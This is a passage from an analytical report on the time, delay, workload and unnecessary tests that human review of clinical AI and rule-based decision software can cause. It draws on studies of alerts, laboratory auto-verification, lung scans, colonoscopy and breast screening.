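An increase from 10 to 11 cases an hour doubles the average total time from 30 to 60 minutes, although the reviewer still has about five spare minutes in an average hour. Queues form because cases arrive in bunches, and she cannot use the idle minutes from a quiet spell to clear them. At 12 cases an hour, the queue would keep growing. With 10 cases an hour, spending 27 seconds longer on each would also double the average total time. Asking her to type a reason for every decision could easily add that much.

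Real queues don't meet these assumptions. Reviewers go home at night, and a scanner may send results in batches, and both lengthen the wait. A reviewer who sees a long list may also hurry, which shortens the wait but probably makes her less accurate.

Hospitals often let urgent cases jump the queue. Suppose 2 of the 10 hourly cases are urgent, and the reviewer always finishes the case she is reading before taking an urgent one next. Urgent cases then wait 5 minutes before she opens them, down from 25. The other eight wait 30 minutes, up from 25, so the average across all ten is still 25. If the hospital marks half the cases as urgent, those wait about 7 minutes and the rest about 43.

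Reviewing urgent cases first is worth the longer wait for other patients if the urgency labels are right. But if the AI's output sets the priority, an emergency it misses goes to the back of the queue, and the reviewer takes longest to reach the errors that most need correcting. To detect this, researchers should report waiting times by patients' final diagnoses as well as by the AI's labels.

### The warfarin alert that delayed treatment

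The best-known evidence on delay comes from a randomised trial of a hard-stop alert, published in 2010 by Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. The alert warned against combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because taking both raises the risk of bleeding. It followed a fixed rule and did not involve AI.

HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident doctors, to two groups. In one, a pop-up window blocked any order that would combine the drugs. It was a "nearly" hard stop because the clinician could get past it by recording that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, or by telephoning the pharmacy, but in no other way. In the control group, the software did not block the order, and a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber about the combination,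 as was already usual.

The alert had a large effect on prescribing. Clinicians in the hard-stop group did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2 per cent of 194 alerts, which the researchers called the desired response. The figure in the control group was 13.5 per cent of 148 alerts. However, four patients in the hard-stop group had clinically important delays in treatment they needed, two with warfarin and two with the antibiotic.

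The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Strom thought that prescribers had probably become distracted and never called the pharmacist. If so, nobody was dealing with the order for most of the delay. The trial's main measure could not reveal this problem, because if a doctor forgot about a drug that the patient needed and so didn't reorder it within ten minutes, the measure would have counted that as a success.

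The researchers found the delays because the university's ethics board had insisted on monitoring. The board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the alert was so likely to work that withholding it from the control group might be unethical. The board allowed the trial on the condition that it would end early if patients were getting hurt, then stopped it after about six of the planned seven months. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that the hospitals abandoned the alert.

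Accounts differ on whether the delays hurt anyone. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said that none of the four patients came to harm. But Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". David Bates, who wrote an editorial on the trial, was most worried about the antibiotic, because it is the best drug for some serious infections. He judged that going without it was riskier for these patients than taking the combination would have been. That risk is a good reason to stop a trial, but it doesn't show that anyone was harmed. The trial established that treatment was late, but did not establish that the delay injured a patient.

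The trial also did not establish how often such an alert delays treatment. Four delays in 194 alerts is about one in 50, but four is too few for a reliable estimate. If a delay had been equally likely after any alert in either group, there would still have been about a one-in-ten chance of all four falling in the hard-stop group. The alert is nevertheless the most plausible cause, since it blocked the orders. The trial's main result also concerned prescribing rather than bleeding, so it cannot show whether the alert prevented more harm than it risked.

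Later reviews have not filled these gaps. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) covered 32 articles on hard stops. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, most studies of how care was delivered found that it improved, and hard stops did better than softer alerts in three of the four studies that compared them. But no study compared how often the two kinds of alert led to adverse events.

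Some clinicians also worked around the hard stops. In one study, they avoided a template for medical notes because it contained hard stops. In another, the researchers suspected that staff had entered false data to stay below the threshold for an alert. A hospital that measured only the time to complete an order would see no delay in the second case, although the patient's record might be wrong.

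*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies of alerts and prompts, nearly all of which reported better prescribing. The review identifies Strom's trial as an exception because of the treatment delays. Most of the other studies may have had no such delays, but researchers who did not check for late treatment would have missed it.

### Laboratory results

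Laboratories allow a more direct comparison between human and automatic release. Traditionally, a specialist or technologist checks a blood test result before the patient's doctor sees it. Many laboratories now let software release results that pass a set of checks, and send only the others to a person. Most of this software uses fixed rules rather than AI.

*The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) compared turnaround times at a Turkish university hospital in the month before auto-verification was introduced and an equivalent month after. The software applied rules to blood chemistry and hormone tests. Among other things, the rules checked that the analyser was working properly, that the value was within set limits and that it had not changed too much since the patient's last test. Some rules compared results with one another, because very high potassium together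 with low calcium, for example, can mean that an additive from another tube has contaminated the sample. If a result broke any rule, the software sent it to a specialist.

| | Before automatic release | After automatic release |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency tests: median time | 47 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Emergency tests: slowest quarter took at least | 65 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Emergency tests: share over the 75-minute target | 16.9 per cent | 14.2 per cent |
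| Routine tests: median time | 80 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Routine tests: share over the 240-minute target | 3.2 per cent | 2.9 per cent |

The median time for emergency tests was well within the target even before the change, but one result in six was late, and afterwards one in seven was. The times are measured from when the laboratory accepted the sample, so they include the analysis, and we cannot tell from them how much of the remaining delay came from human review. The study also had no comparison laboratory, although Çinpolat reports no major changes in staff or equipment and a similar number of tests.

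The software automatically released 71 per cent of individual results, but it released every result for only 21 per cent of tubes. Doctors often order many tests on one tube, and even a healthy person who has 20 tests has a 64 per cent chance of at least one result outside the normal range. A doctor who needs the whole report will therefore usually still wait for a specialist. The abnormal results that the rules hold back are also more likely to need action. The laboratory avoided part of this problem for dangerously abnormal values by notifying the clinician before verifying the result.

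Human review caught an error in the software's rules. For several months before fully switching on the system, the laboratory showed the software's decisions beside results that people were still checking. Staff noticed that small disturbances, such as an unstable voltage, could slightly shift sodium and similar measurements, and that the software kept approving the altered results. The laboratory then narrowed the software's limits. But it did not compare human and automatic decisions on every sample, so nobody knows how many faulty results the final system released, or how many of them a specialist would have caught.

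Other laboratories have weak evidence on missed errors. In a trial run described in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, fixed rules passed 4,540 specimens. Two senior technologists reviewed a random 151 of these and found no errors, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate could be as high as about 2 per cent, or about 90 of the 4,540.

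*Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* notes that patients and clinicians had reported no obvious mistakes in blood-clotting test results for nearly two years, and infers that automatic release was at least as safe as manual release. But a doctor has little reason to complain about a wrong result that looks plausible.

Sometimes a result waits because of the reviewers' schedule rather than because it is hard to review. In *Benefit analysis of the auto-verification system of intelligent inspection for microorganisms*, an instrument finished identifying bacteria at about 12.30, and technologists checked the reports one by one after lunch. With automatic verification, they could upload the results with a click as soon as the instrument finished, and about two thirds of the preliminary reports were ready before lunch. The average turnaround fell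 from 35.2 to 31.9 hours.

### AI that releases laboratory results

AI may be able to release more results than fixed rules can. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, describes a system by Zhu and colleagues that learned from 6,382 laboratory reports. In a double-blind test during normal operations, the system passed 88.14 per cent of reports and the median turnaround fell from 89 to 68 minutes. Its false-negative rate was 0.62 per cent. If that is a share of faulty reports, the system stopped nearly all of them, but if it is a share of all reports, 62 in every 10,000 would be faulty and reach doctors. The review recommends that studies report wrongly released and wrongly held results separately, because the first can mislead a doctor while the second delays a valid result.

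*Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) gives enough detail to count both. The study used past blood counts to compare AI with the fixed rules of a hospital in southern Thailand. With the AI set to catch 95 per cent of the results that needed human review, the reported percentages imply the following numbers for the 12,641 results in the test set.

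| | Fixed rules | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Needed review but would have gone out automatically | about 430 | about 190 |
| Acceptable but held for review | about 4,760 | about 1,620 |

The AI did better on both measures. It would have spared about 3,100 patients an unnecessary wait, although the study did not measure how long they waited. If a person checked every result that the AI would release, they would have to review about 7,300 results and would find that roughly one in 38 needed attention.

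That estimate assumes that the human reviewer is always right, because the study mostly used manual counts as the reference standard. In nearly all the results labelled as needing review, the machine's breakdown of white blood cells differed too much from a manual count. Many of these differences may also not have affected treatment.

None of these laboratory studies shows that faster release improved patients' health. Çinpolat suggests that saving six minutes may help in emergencies such as sepsis, which is plausible but untested. A laboratory could test this by skipping the review for a random share of eligible results, but the effect of saving six minutes would probably be too small to detect. Such a trial would be more useful where the usual wait is hours.

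### Pharmacist approval of urgent orders

Hospitals already recognise that some decisions cannot wait for a check. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* reports that inspectors expect US hospitals to have a pharmacist review nearly every drug order before the patient receives the drug. One exception is for critically ill patients who might be harmed by the wait. The pharmacist's review is of a doctor's order and involves no AI, but a hospital could make the same exception for an AI recommendation.

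The exception also makes the effect of approval hard to measure. As with the changed warfarin doses, the patients differ, and those whose drugs bypass the pharmacist are sicker than the rest. A hospital could compare similar emergencies when a pharmacist was and was not available, though it may also be short of doctors and nurses during the hours without a pharmacist.

Review can be slow even without a queue. In *Pharmacist Remote Review of Medication Prescriptions for Appropriateness*, a pharmacist took an average of 8.9 minutes to review a record from a children's intensive care unit, or about 6.7 records an hour. Under the assumptions of the earlier queue, the average total time, including waiting and review, would be about 34 minutes with five arrivals an hour and 81 minutes with six. Checking a single emergency order should be quicker than reviewing a whole record, but a pharmacist busy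 with other work may not see the order right away.

The pharmacist in that study sent the doctors 186 forms about 109 children over seven months. The pharmacist often found something to raise, but the forms don't show how many mistakes would have reached a child without the review or how many the pharmacist missed.

For emergency orders, a hospital can release the first dose immediately and have a pharmacist review the order right afterwards, in time to prevent a second dose if the first was a mistake. This makes sense when waiting is riskier than a single wrong dose. For a drug that can kill in one dose, the hospital might instead keep a pharmacist free to approve orders at once, which means paying for some idle time.

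### Diabetic eye screening

The systems that release diabetic eye results without human review use AI, unlike most laboratory software. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so clinics photograph patients' eyes to find the damage early. In many services, trained graders read the photographs later. Since 2018 the FDA has authorised AI systems that can give a result without a specialist reading the images, so the patient can get it before leaving the clinic.

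Releasing the AI's result immediately may shorten the wait for treatment only slightly. If graders take three days and an appointment with an eye specialist takes another six weeks, an immediate result would cut the total from 45 days to 42. Three days is unlikely to matter when damage develops slowly. The larger benefit may be that the clinic can book the appointment before the patient leaves, since some people never respond to a letter.

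Automatic release could also lengthen the wait for a specialist. If graders would have dismissed many of the AI's false alarms, removing the graders would send those healthy patients to the specialist too, and people with disease would wait longer. A study that measured only the time to a result would show a faster service even if treatment started later than before. Studies should therefore follow patients from photograph to treatment and count those whose disease the AI or the graders missed.

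## Unnecessary tests and treatments

In eye screening, a grader who dismisses an AI's false alarm spares a healthy person an appointment with a specialist. Reviewers can also order unnecessary tests that the patient would not have had under AI alone. To count these, a researcher has to find out whether the AI or the reviewer caused each unnecessary test.

### Which tests the check adds

A reviewer adds a test when she rejects the AI's advice not to test, as when a cardiologist orders a heart scan even though the software rated disease unlikely. She may also order a test to settle a disagreement, for example when the AI reads a chest X-ray as pneumonia but she thinks the lungs are clear. If the AI had decided alone, the patient would have started antibiotics without further tests. If the doctor orders a CT scan to find out which reading is right, her check has added a scan, whatever it shows.

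An unnecessary test can also start with a false finding by the AI. If the AI marks healthy tissue as suspicious and the reviewer agrees to a biopsy, the biopsy should be counted as a harm of the AI, even though the order is in the reviewer's name, because the patient would have had the same biopsy without her. If she should have recognised the false finding, the check failed to prevent the biopsy but still didn't cause it.

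| What happens | Tests under AI alone | Tests with review | Change due to the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises against a test, reviewer orders it | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Reviewer disagrees with the AI and orders a test to settle it | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AI makes a false finding, reviewer accepts it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AI makes a false finding, reviewer dismisses it | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Review can also prevent tests, as the last row shows. In the London breast-screening study, human reading and arbitration spared about 1,700 healthy women a recall. As with errors, a study should separately report the tests that reviewers add and the tests they prevent. Extra readings of existing images, as in the GEMINI evaluation of AI in Scottish breast screening, take staff time but do not add tests for the patient.

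### When a test is unnecessary

A test that the check adds is unnecessary if, given what the clinician knew when she ordered it, the likely benefit was too small to justify the risk and cost. A negative result doesn't make a test unnecessary. If one in ten patients with certain symptoms has a dangerous blood clot, a doctor who scans all ten will get about nine negative results, and she may have been right to order every scan. A scan ordered for no good reason is still unnecessary even if it happens to find something.

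Much of the research on unnecessary tests concerns CT pulmonary angiography, a scan for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). The clot can kill, so doctors are reluctant to risk missing one. But the scan exposes the patient to radiation and to a contrast dye that may injure the kidneys. *A Computerized Method for Measuring Computed Tomography Pulmonary Angiography Yield* (Richardson, Solomon and colleagues, 2018) cites a lifetime cancer risk as high as 2.76 per cent and a 14 per cent risk of kidney injury. The scan probably causes fewer kidney injuries than that, because people sick enough to need it also develop kidney problems for other reasons.

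When a clot is unlikely enough, testing for it does more harm than good. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) cites studies that support ruling out a clot once its probability falls below 2 per cent. *Knowledge Translation of the PERC Rule for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* (Drescher, Fried and colleagues, 2017) lists needless treatment with blood thinners after a false positive as one of the harms of further testing.

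To judge a past decision fairly, researchers should not know how it turned out. In *Assessment of the Utilization of Validated Diagnostic Predictive Tools and D-Dimer*, two reviewers used three standard scoring rules to estimate the risk of a clot for 917 patients scanned at a New York hospital, without seeing the scan results. Both reviewers put 61 per cent of the patients at low risk by one rule, just over half by another and 20 per cent by the third.

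AuntMinnie's *Why are doctors overriding CT guidelines for PE patients?* describes a study in which the choice of rule also matters. Between 25 and 37 per cent of the scans went against guidelines, depending on the rule, and about 22 per cent went against every rule. Researchers counting unnecessary tests should therefore choose a rule before they see the results, and report how the count changes under another.

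### Measuring added tests

The basic measure is the number of tests per 100 patients, compared with AI alone, and it must include patients who had no test. Total numbers of tests can mislead. AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support boosts PE diagnostic yield on CTPA* describes a study at a hospital that introduced software to advise doctors on lung scans. Doctors ordered 2,429 scans in the year after the software was introduced, 17 per cent fewer than in the year before. Scan use reportedly fell by only 7.4 per cent, presumably because the hospital also admitted fewer patients.

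Researchers also measure diagnostic yield, the share of tests that find the disease. The most useful figure for a human check is the yield of just the tests it adds. Suppose AI alone would order 20 scans per 100 patients and find 4 clots, while AI plus human review would order 30 and find 5. The overall yield falls only from 20 to 17 per cent, but the 10 added scans find just one more clot, a yield of 10 per cent. A hospital can then judge whether one more diagnosis is worth 10 more scans.

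Yield doesn't measure what happens to patients who were not scanned. Dunne, Ip and colleagues (2015) found in *Effect of Evidence-based Clinical Decision Support on the Use and Yield* that scans fell from 26.0 to 22.8 per 1,000 admissions after a hospital introduced similar software, with no significant change in yield. If the yield really stayed the same, doctors also found about 12 per cent fewer clots per admission. The clots they didn't find may have been small ones that needed no treatment, or some may have been dangerous. To find out, researchers would have to follow up the patients who had no scan.

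There is no agreed target for yield either. *Computed Tomography Angiography for Detection of Pulmonary Embolism in Western Australia* reports that scans became much more common between 2003 and 2015 while their yield fell. This suggests overuse, but without a target, it is hard to say how much.

A study should also count complications and any further tests and treatments that the first test leads to. For example, a lung scan may show an unrelated spot that leads to more scans and a biopsy, and the patient may bleed after the biopsy. If the reviewer added the first scan, the study should attribute all of these events to the check. Researchers should follow patients long enough to record these later procedures and subtract those that patients would have had under AI alone.

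### Lung scans after doctors override advice

*Yield of CT Pulmonary Angiography in the Emergency Department When Providers Override* (Yan, Ip and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,993 lung scans at a Boston emergency department. When a doctor ordered a scan, software calculated the patient's Wells score, a standard estimate of clot risk. If the score was 4 or less, an alert suggested a D-dimer blood test first, because a clot is very unlikely in a low-risk patient with a normal D-dimer. The software used a fixed rule rather than AI, and the doctor could ignore the alert.

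Doctors overrode the advice for 589 scans, about a fifth of the total. In 563 of these, they scanned a low-risk patient without a D-dimer test. In the other 26, they ordered the scan despite a normal D-dimer.

| | Doctor overrode the advice | Doctor followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 589 | 2,404 |
| Scans that found a clot | 25 | 270 |
| Yield | 4.2 per cent | 11.2 per cent |
| Scans per clot found | about 24 | about 9 |

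The nearly threefold difference in these figures overstates how much worse doctors' judgement was than the software's, because the group on the right includes patients with Wells scores above 4, who were more likely to have a clot whatever anyone advised. After the researchers adjusted for differences in risk factors, the odds of finding a clot were still 51 per cent lower when doctors overrode the advice. They got a similar result when they compared only low-risk patients.

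That comparison is still uneven, because the low-risk patients whose doctors followed the advice had a scan only if their D-dimer was raised. Suppose 4 of 100 low-risk patients have a clot, and all 4 are among the 50 whose D-dimer is raised. A doctor who scans all 100 gets a yield of 4 per cent, while one who tests D-dimer first and scans only those 50 gets 8 per cent. Both find the same 4 clots, but the first doctor orders 50 unnecessary scans.

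By the same reasoning, a yield about half as high suggests that a D-dimer blood test would have prevented roughly half of the override scans. This estimate assumes that the two groups of patients were otherwise alike and that the test misses no clots. If doctors skipped the test mainly for patients whose D-dimer would have been raised, for example after an operation, fewer scans were avoidable.

None of the 26 scans after a normal D-dimer found a clot, so these scans are the most likely to have been unnecessary. But with so few scans, the true rate of clots could be as high as about 11 per cent. *Utilization of serum D-dimer assays prior to computed tomography pulmonary angiography scans* found clinically significant clots in 2.9 per cent of patients with a negative D-dimer, so scanning such a patient is occasionally warranted.

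Other hospitals show the same pattern, but with very different yields. In the hospital study that AuntMinnie reports, the yield was 18.3 per cent when doctors followed the advice and 14.2 per cent when they overrode it. Those patients were already in hospital, where clots are more common, so even the scans that went against advice had a higher yield than the scans that followed it in Boston. In *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems*, a study of 1,566 emergency patients, scans that doctors ordered on a hunch had a yield of 15 per cent, close to the 17 per cent overall.

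Yan and colleagues included only patients who had a scan. They could not count the patients whom doctors rightly spared a scan by following the advice, or those whom doctors chose not to scan although the software would have recommended it. The study therefore does not show how many scans were done per 100 patients or how many scans doctors' judgement prevented. As with other alerts, an override left the doctor's own decision in place. If a hospital instead let the software decide and asked doctors to check its decisions, the same overrides would count as tests added by the check.

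According to Radiology Business' *When providers follow CDS guidelines, the odds of an acute PE finding*, the researchers think advice is unlikely to work well if doctors can ignore it. One alternative is a hard stop, which blocks the order, but the warfarin trial showed that this can delay treatment. A milder approach is to require doctors to write the patient's risk score and any D-dimer result on the request form. In *Mandatory adherence to diagnostic protocol increases the yield of CTPA*, CTPA yield rose from 23.0 to 29.6 per cent after a hospital introduced this requirement, although the comparison was with earlier patients rather than a randomised group.

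### Harmless polyps and repeat colonoscopies

Colonoscopy shows how easily researchers could blame reviewers for procedures that the AI caused. An endoscopist looks inside the bowel for polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, while many others are harmless. Computer-aided detection uses AI to draw a box around anything on the video that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist then decides whether it is one and whether to remove it, so a person checks every AI finding before it affects the patient.

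*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) sets out the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's 2025 position, drawing on 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. Endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. They also found harmless polyps in more patients with AI, 34.0 per cent compared with 28.8 per cent.

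Endoscopists made the decisions in both groups, so the difference of about five patients per 100 is the effect of giving endoscopists AI. A hospital that looked only at its procedure records might instead blame overcautious staff, because an endoscopist approved the removal of each extra harmless polyp. The difference doesn't measure the effect of having endoscopists check the AI. To measure that, researchers would need to compare what endoscopists removed with what they would have removed by following every AI alert.

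Endoscopists can dismiss a bubble or a fold of the bowel that the AI has marked by mistake, but they have little freedom to leave a real polyp alone, because the usual practice is to remove nearly every polyp and send it to a pathologist. As a result, they remove more than 2,000 tiny polyps for each cancer they prevent, according to *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*. Some AI systems are designed to distinguish harmless polyps from dangerous ones during the procedure, but the *Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* considers them not yet ready to decide whether to remove a polyp.

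An endoscopist who removes a tiny, harmless polyp usually doesn't know it is harmless, so by the definition above she hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But the patient has had a procedure with no benefit, and the AI's extra detections have made such procedures more common.

Finding more adenomas also leads to more colonoscopies, because guidelines base the timing of the next colonoscopy on the number and size of a patient's adenomas. Bretthauer and colleagues used a model to estimate the effects of AI over ten years. For every 10,000 people, 635 more would need a follow-up colonoscopy, while 11 fewer would develop bowel cancer and 2 fewer would die of it. That is about 58 more people in follow-up for each cancer prevented. The follow-up estimate is fairly precise, but the margin of error for cancers runs from 35 fewer to 17 more.

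Experts disagree about whether using AI in colonoscopy is worthwhile. The European panel voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour of AI, while a BMJ panel working from the same evidence made a weak recommendation against routine use. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) makes no recommendation for or against it because the evidence on cancer and deaths is so uncertain, according to the AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*. Benjamin Lebwohl, one of the AGA guideline's authors, is confident that AI will lead to "more polyps removed and more colonoscopies" but less sure about its effect on cancer, according to *AI shows promise in colonoscopy, but uncertainty remains* from Becker's ASC.

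A newer randomised trial suggests that a human check can limit some of the extra procedures. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,356 patients at four hospitals in Taiwan whose endoscopists were already good at finding adenomas. They removed harmless polyps at a rate of 4.6 per cent with AI and 4.1 per cent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers take this as a sign that endoscopists could tell the AI's false alarms from real lesions.

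They may be right, but the rate seems to depend on a narrow definition of harmless-polyp removal. Endoscopists in the trial removed all the polyps they found, and the averages imply that they removed about 56 polyps other than adenomas per 100 patients with AI and 51 without it. A few of these were serrated lesions, which can also become cancerous. Measuring how many procedures the endoscopists prevented would require a trial that recorded each AI alert, what the endoscopist did about it and what the pathologist found.

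In this trial, the AI increased follow-up under American guidelines, which recommended a repeat colonoscopy in three to five years for 10.4 per cent of the AI group and 7.2 per cent of the other group. European guidelines recommended a repeat in three years for almost equal shares of the two groups, 18.4 and 17.9 per cent. Much of the extra surveillance therefore depends on which guideline a hospital follows. Most of the extra adenomas were 5 millimetres or smaller, and the AI did not significantly increase the detection of advanced ones. The AGA suggests reconsidering the intervals as AI finds more polyps.

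### Test spending by AI and by doctors

If AI alone orders fewer tests than doctors do, a doctor who checks it might add some back. The JAMA essay that predicts doctors will make AI's performance worse cites a Microsoft study on this point. According to Medical Economics, the essay says Microsoft's system made about four times as many correct diagnoses as doctors did, at a 19.1 per cent lower cost per case.

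*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. Another AI model supplies the answers and invents plausible results for tests that the original case didn't include. The researchers took test prices from one American health system's price list and added 300 dollars for each visit.

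They tested several AI models, including OpenAI's o3, with simple instructions. They also built an "orchestrator", which makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One member argues against the leading diagnosis, and another looks for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that are unlikely to help.

| | Correct diagnoses (%) | Average cost per case (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19.9 | 2,963 |
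| o3 with simple instructions | 78.6 | 7,850 |
| Orchestrator with a budget | 79.9 | 2,396 |
| Orchestrator without a budget | 81.9 | 4,735 |
| Several orchestrator panels combined | 85.5 | 7,184 |

AI alone can therefore cost much more than doctors or somewhat less, depending on how its developers set it up. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The o3 model investigated a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The orchestrator began with a question about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. A human reviewer could have prevented an unnecessary test by questioning o3's brain scan, or caused one by adding a brain scan to the orchestrator's plan "to be safe".

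The comparison with doctors has serious limits. The 21 doctors were all generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they could not search the internet or use AI. In practice, they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. The four in five patients they failed to diagnose would also have needed more tests, so the $2,963 figure leaves out much of the cost of their care.

The doctors also saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures in the table cover all 304. An orchestrator apparently running without a budget cost 5,084 dollars on the 56 cases, about 7 per cent more than the 4,735 dollars for the full set. If the cheaper version's cost rose by the same proportion, its saving over the doctors would shrink from 19 to about 13 per cent.

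The doctors used an interface that led them to order tests one at a time, while the AI could order several at once. When Nori and colleagues made the orchestrator order one test at a time, its accuracy stayed the same and its cost fell to $3,991. If doctors also save money by ordering tests singly, the set-up made their testing look cheaper relative to the AI's.

A more basic problem is that every patient in the simulation had a disease to find. The researchers could not measure false positives because no patient was healthy or had a minor complaint that would go away by itself. Most tests are unnecessary for such patients. An AI that orders few tests when it searches for a rare disease might still order too many for ordinary headaches.

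Cost is also a poor measure of unnecessary testing, because one MRI scan can cost as much as many blood tests, and an expensive test may be exactly what the patient needs. No doctor in the study reviewed the AI's choices, so its figures cannot show how many tests a human check would add or prevent. Adding a group of doctors who could approve, cancel or add to the orchestrator's orders would make it possible to measure this, provided that the cases included healthy people.

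## The time and workload of reviewing

A check uses staff time even when the reviewer agrees with the AI and orders no tests. A hospital could estimate this workload by multiplying the number of cases by the minutes each review takes. But reviewers also spend time settling disagreements, recording their decisions and finding their place again after an interruption. A fuller estimate, with every term in minutes, is:

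workload = (cases reviewed × minutes per case) + disagreements + documentation + interruptions

The invented reviewer from earlier corrects half of the AI's errors and makes 2 per cent of its correct outputs wrong, and the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. Reviewing 1,000 outputs at two minutes each takes her 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours. She rejects 68 of them (50 rightly and 18 wrongly), and if each rejection takes five more minutes to settle, that adds 340 minutes. Signing off every case at 15 seconds each adds 250 minutes, and 30 interruptions that each delay her by four minutes add 120. The total is about 45 hours, a third more than the simple estimate.

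### Reviews per error prevented

With *a*, *c* and *i* again standing for the AI error rate, the correction rate and the introduced-error rate, each review prevents a net *ac* − (1 − *a*)*i* errors on average. Dividing 1 by that figure gives the number of reviews needed to prevent one error:

reviews per net error prevented = 1 / [ac − (1 − a)i]

For this reviewer it is 1 / (0.05 − 0.018), or about 31 reviews. At two minutes each, they take her about 62 minutes, or 85 minutes including disagreements, documentation and interruptions. The table shows how the figure changes with the AI error rate if her own two rates stay the same.

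| AI error rate | Reviews per net error prevented | Time at two minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 12 | 24 minutes |
| 10 per cent | 31 | 62 minutes |
| 5 per cent | 167 | 5.6 hours |
| 4 per cent | 1,250 | 42 hours |
| 2 per cent | None: review adds errors | |

When the AI makes fewer errors, the reviewer spends much more time preventing each one. Halving the AI error rate from 10 to 5 per cent multiplies that time by more than five. When the rate is just above the break-even point of 3.8 per cent, she works for a week to prevent a single error.

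A check can also take less time per prevented error and still be worse. Suppose the reviewer spends one minute per case instead of two, and her correction rate drops from 50 to 35 per cent. With the AI wrong in 10 per cent of cases, she now needs 59 reviews to prevent an error. These take 59 minutes, slightly less than before, but she prevents only 17 errors per 1,000 patients instead of 32. As with the break-even point, it is safer to calculate the figures for missed disease and false alarms separately.

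### Replacing one of two readers

Breast screening already uses so much human reading that AI can reduce the total workload even if people still check its decisions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) estimated the reduction using past mammograms from five British screening services. It replaced the second human reader with Google's AI, as the London arbitration study did.

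| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reads by people | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4 per cent |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3 per cent |
| Total, with one arbitration counted as five reads | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1 per cent |

Initial reads fell by slightly less than half, because the AI could not process the mammograms of about 9,000 of the 125,000 women, who still needed two human readers. Arbitrations increased because the AI and the remaining reader disagreed more often than two human readers did.

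Kelly and colleagues calculated the 32 per cent saving without timing the readers in this study. They used timings from research published in 2005, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and an ordinary read took 25, and rounded the ratio to five. At 25 seconds per read, the saving comes to about 640 hours.

According to the table, the AI removes 115,973 initial reads and adds 4,668 arbitrations, or about 25 reads removed for each arbitration added. An arbitration would therefore have to take as long as 25 initial reads, or a little over ten minutes of staff time, to cancel the saving. One person is unlikely to need that long, but services often use a panel. If two people each spent 132 seconds, an arbitration would take as much staff time as roughly ten reads, and the saving would shrink to 21 per cent. With three people, the saving would be about 13 per cent.

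The number of extra arbitrations matters as much as their length. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar simulation with a different AI system on 275,900 past screenings in Britain and Hungary. Arbitration rose from 3.3 to 12.3 per cent of cases, or 9 more per 100, compared with about 4 more per 100 in Kelly and colleagues' study. The estimated saving was 44.8 per cent if an arbitration takes as long as one read and 30.0 per cent if it takes as long as four. Because there are more arbitrations, the saving would disappear if each took as long as about 11 reads, compared with 25 in Kelly and colleagues' study.

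A poorly chosen threshold could produce even more arbitrations. When Kelly and colleagues ran the AI silently at two London services, it initially flagged 11.3 per cent of women for recall at one and 12.3 per cent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 per cent. The researchers had set the threshold using mammograms from about eight years earlier, and the X-ray machines and the readers' habits had since changed. They then raised it to try to keep arbitrations below 2.5 times the usual number. At that limit, the retrospective figures would give a saving of only 20 per cent, which would disappear if an arbitration took as long as ten reads.

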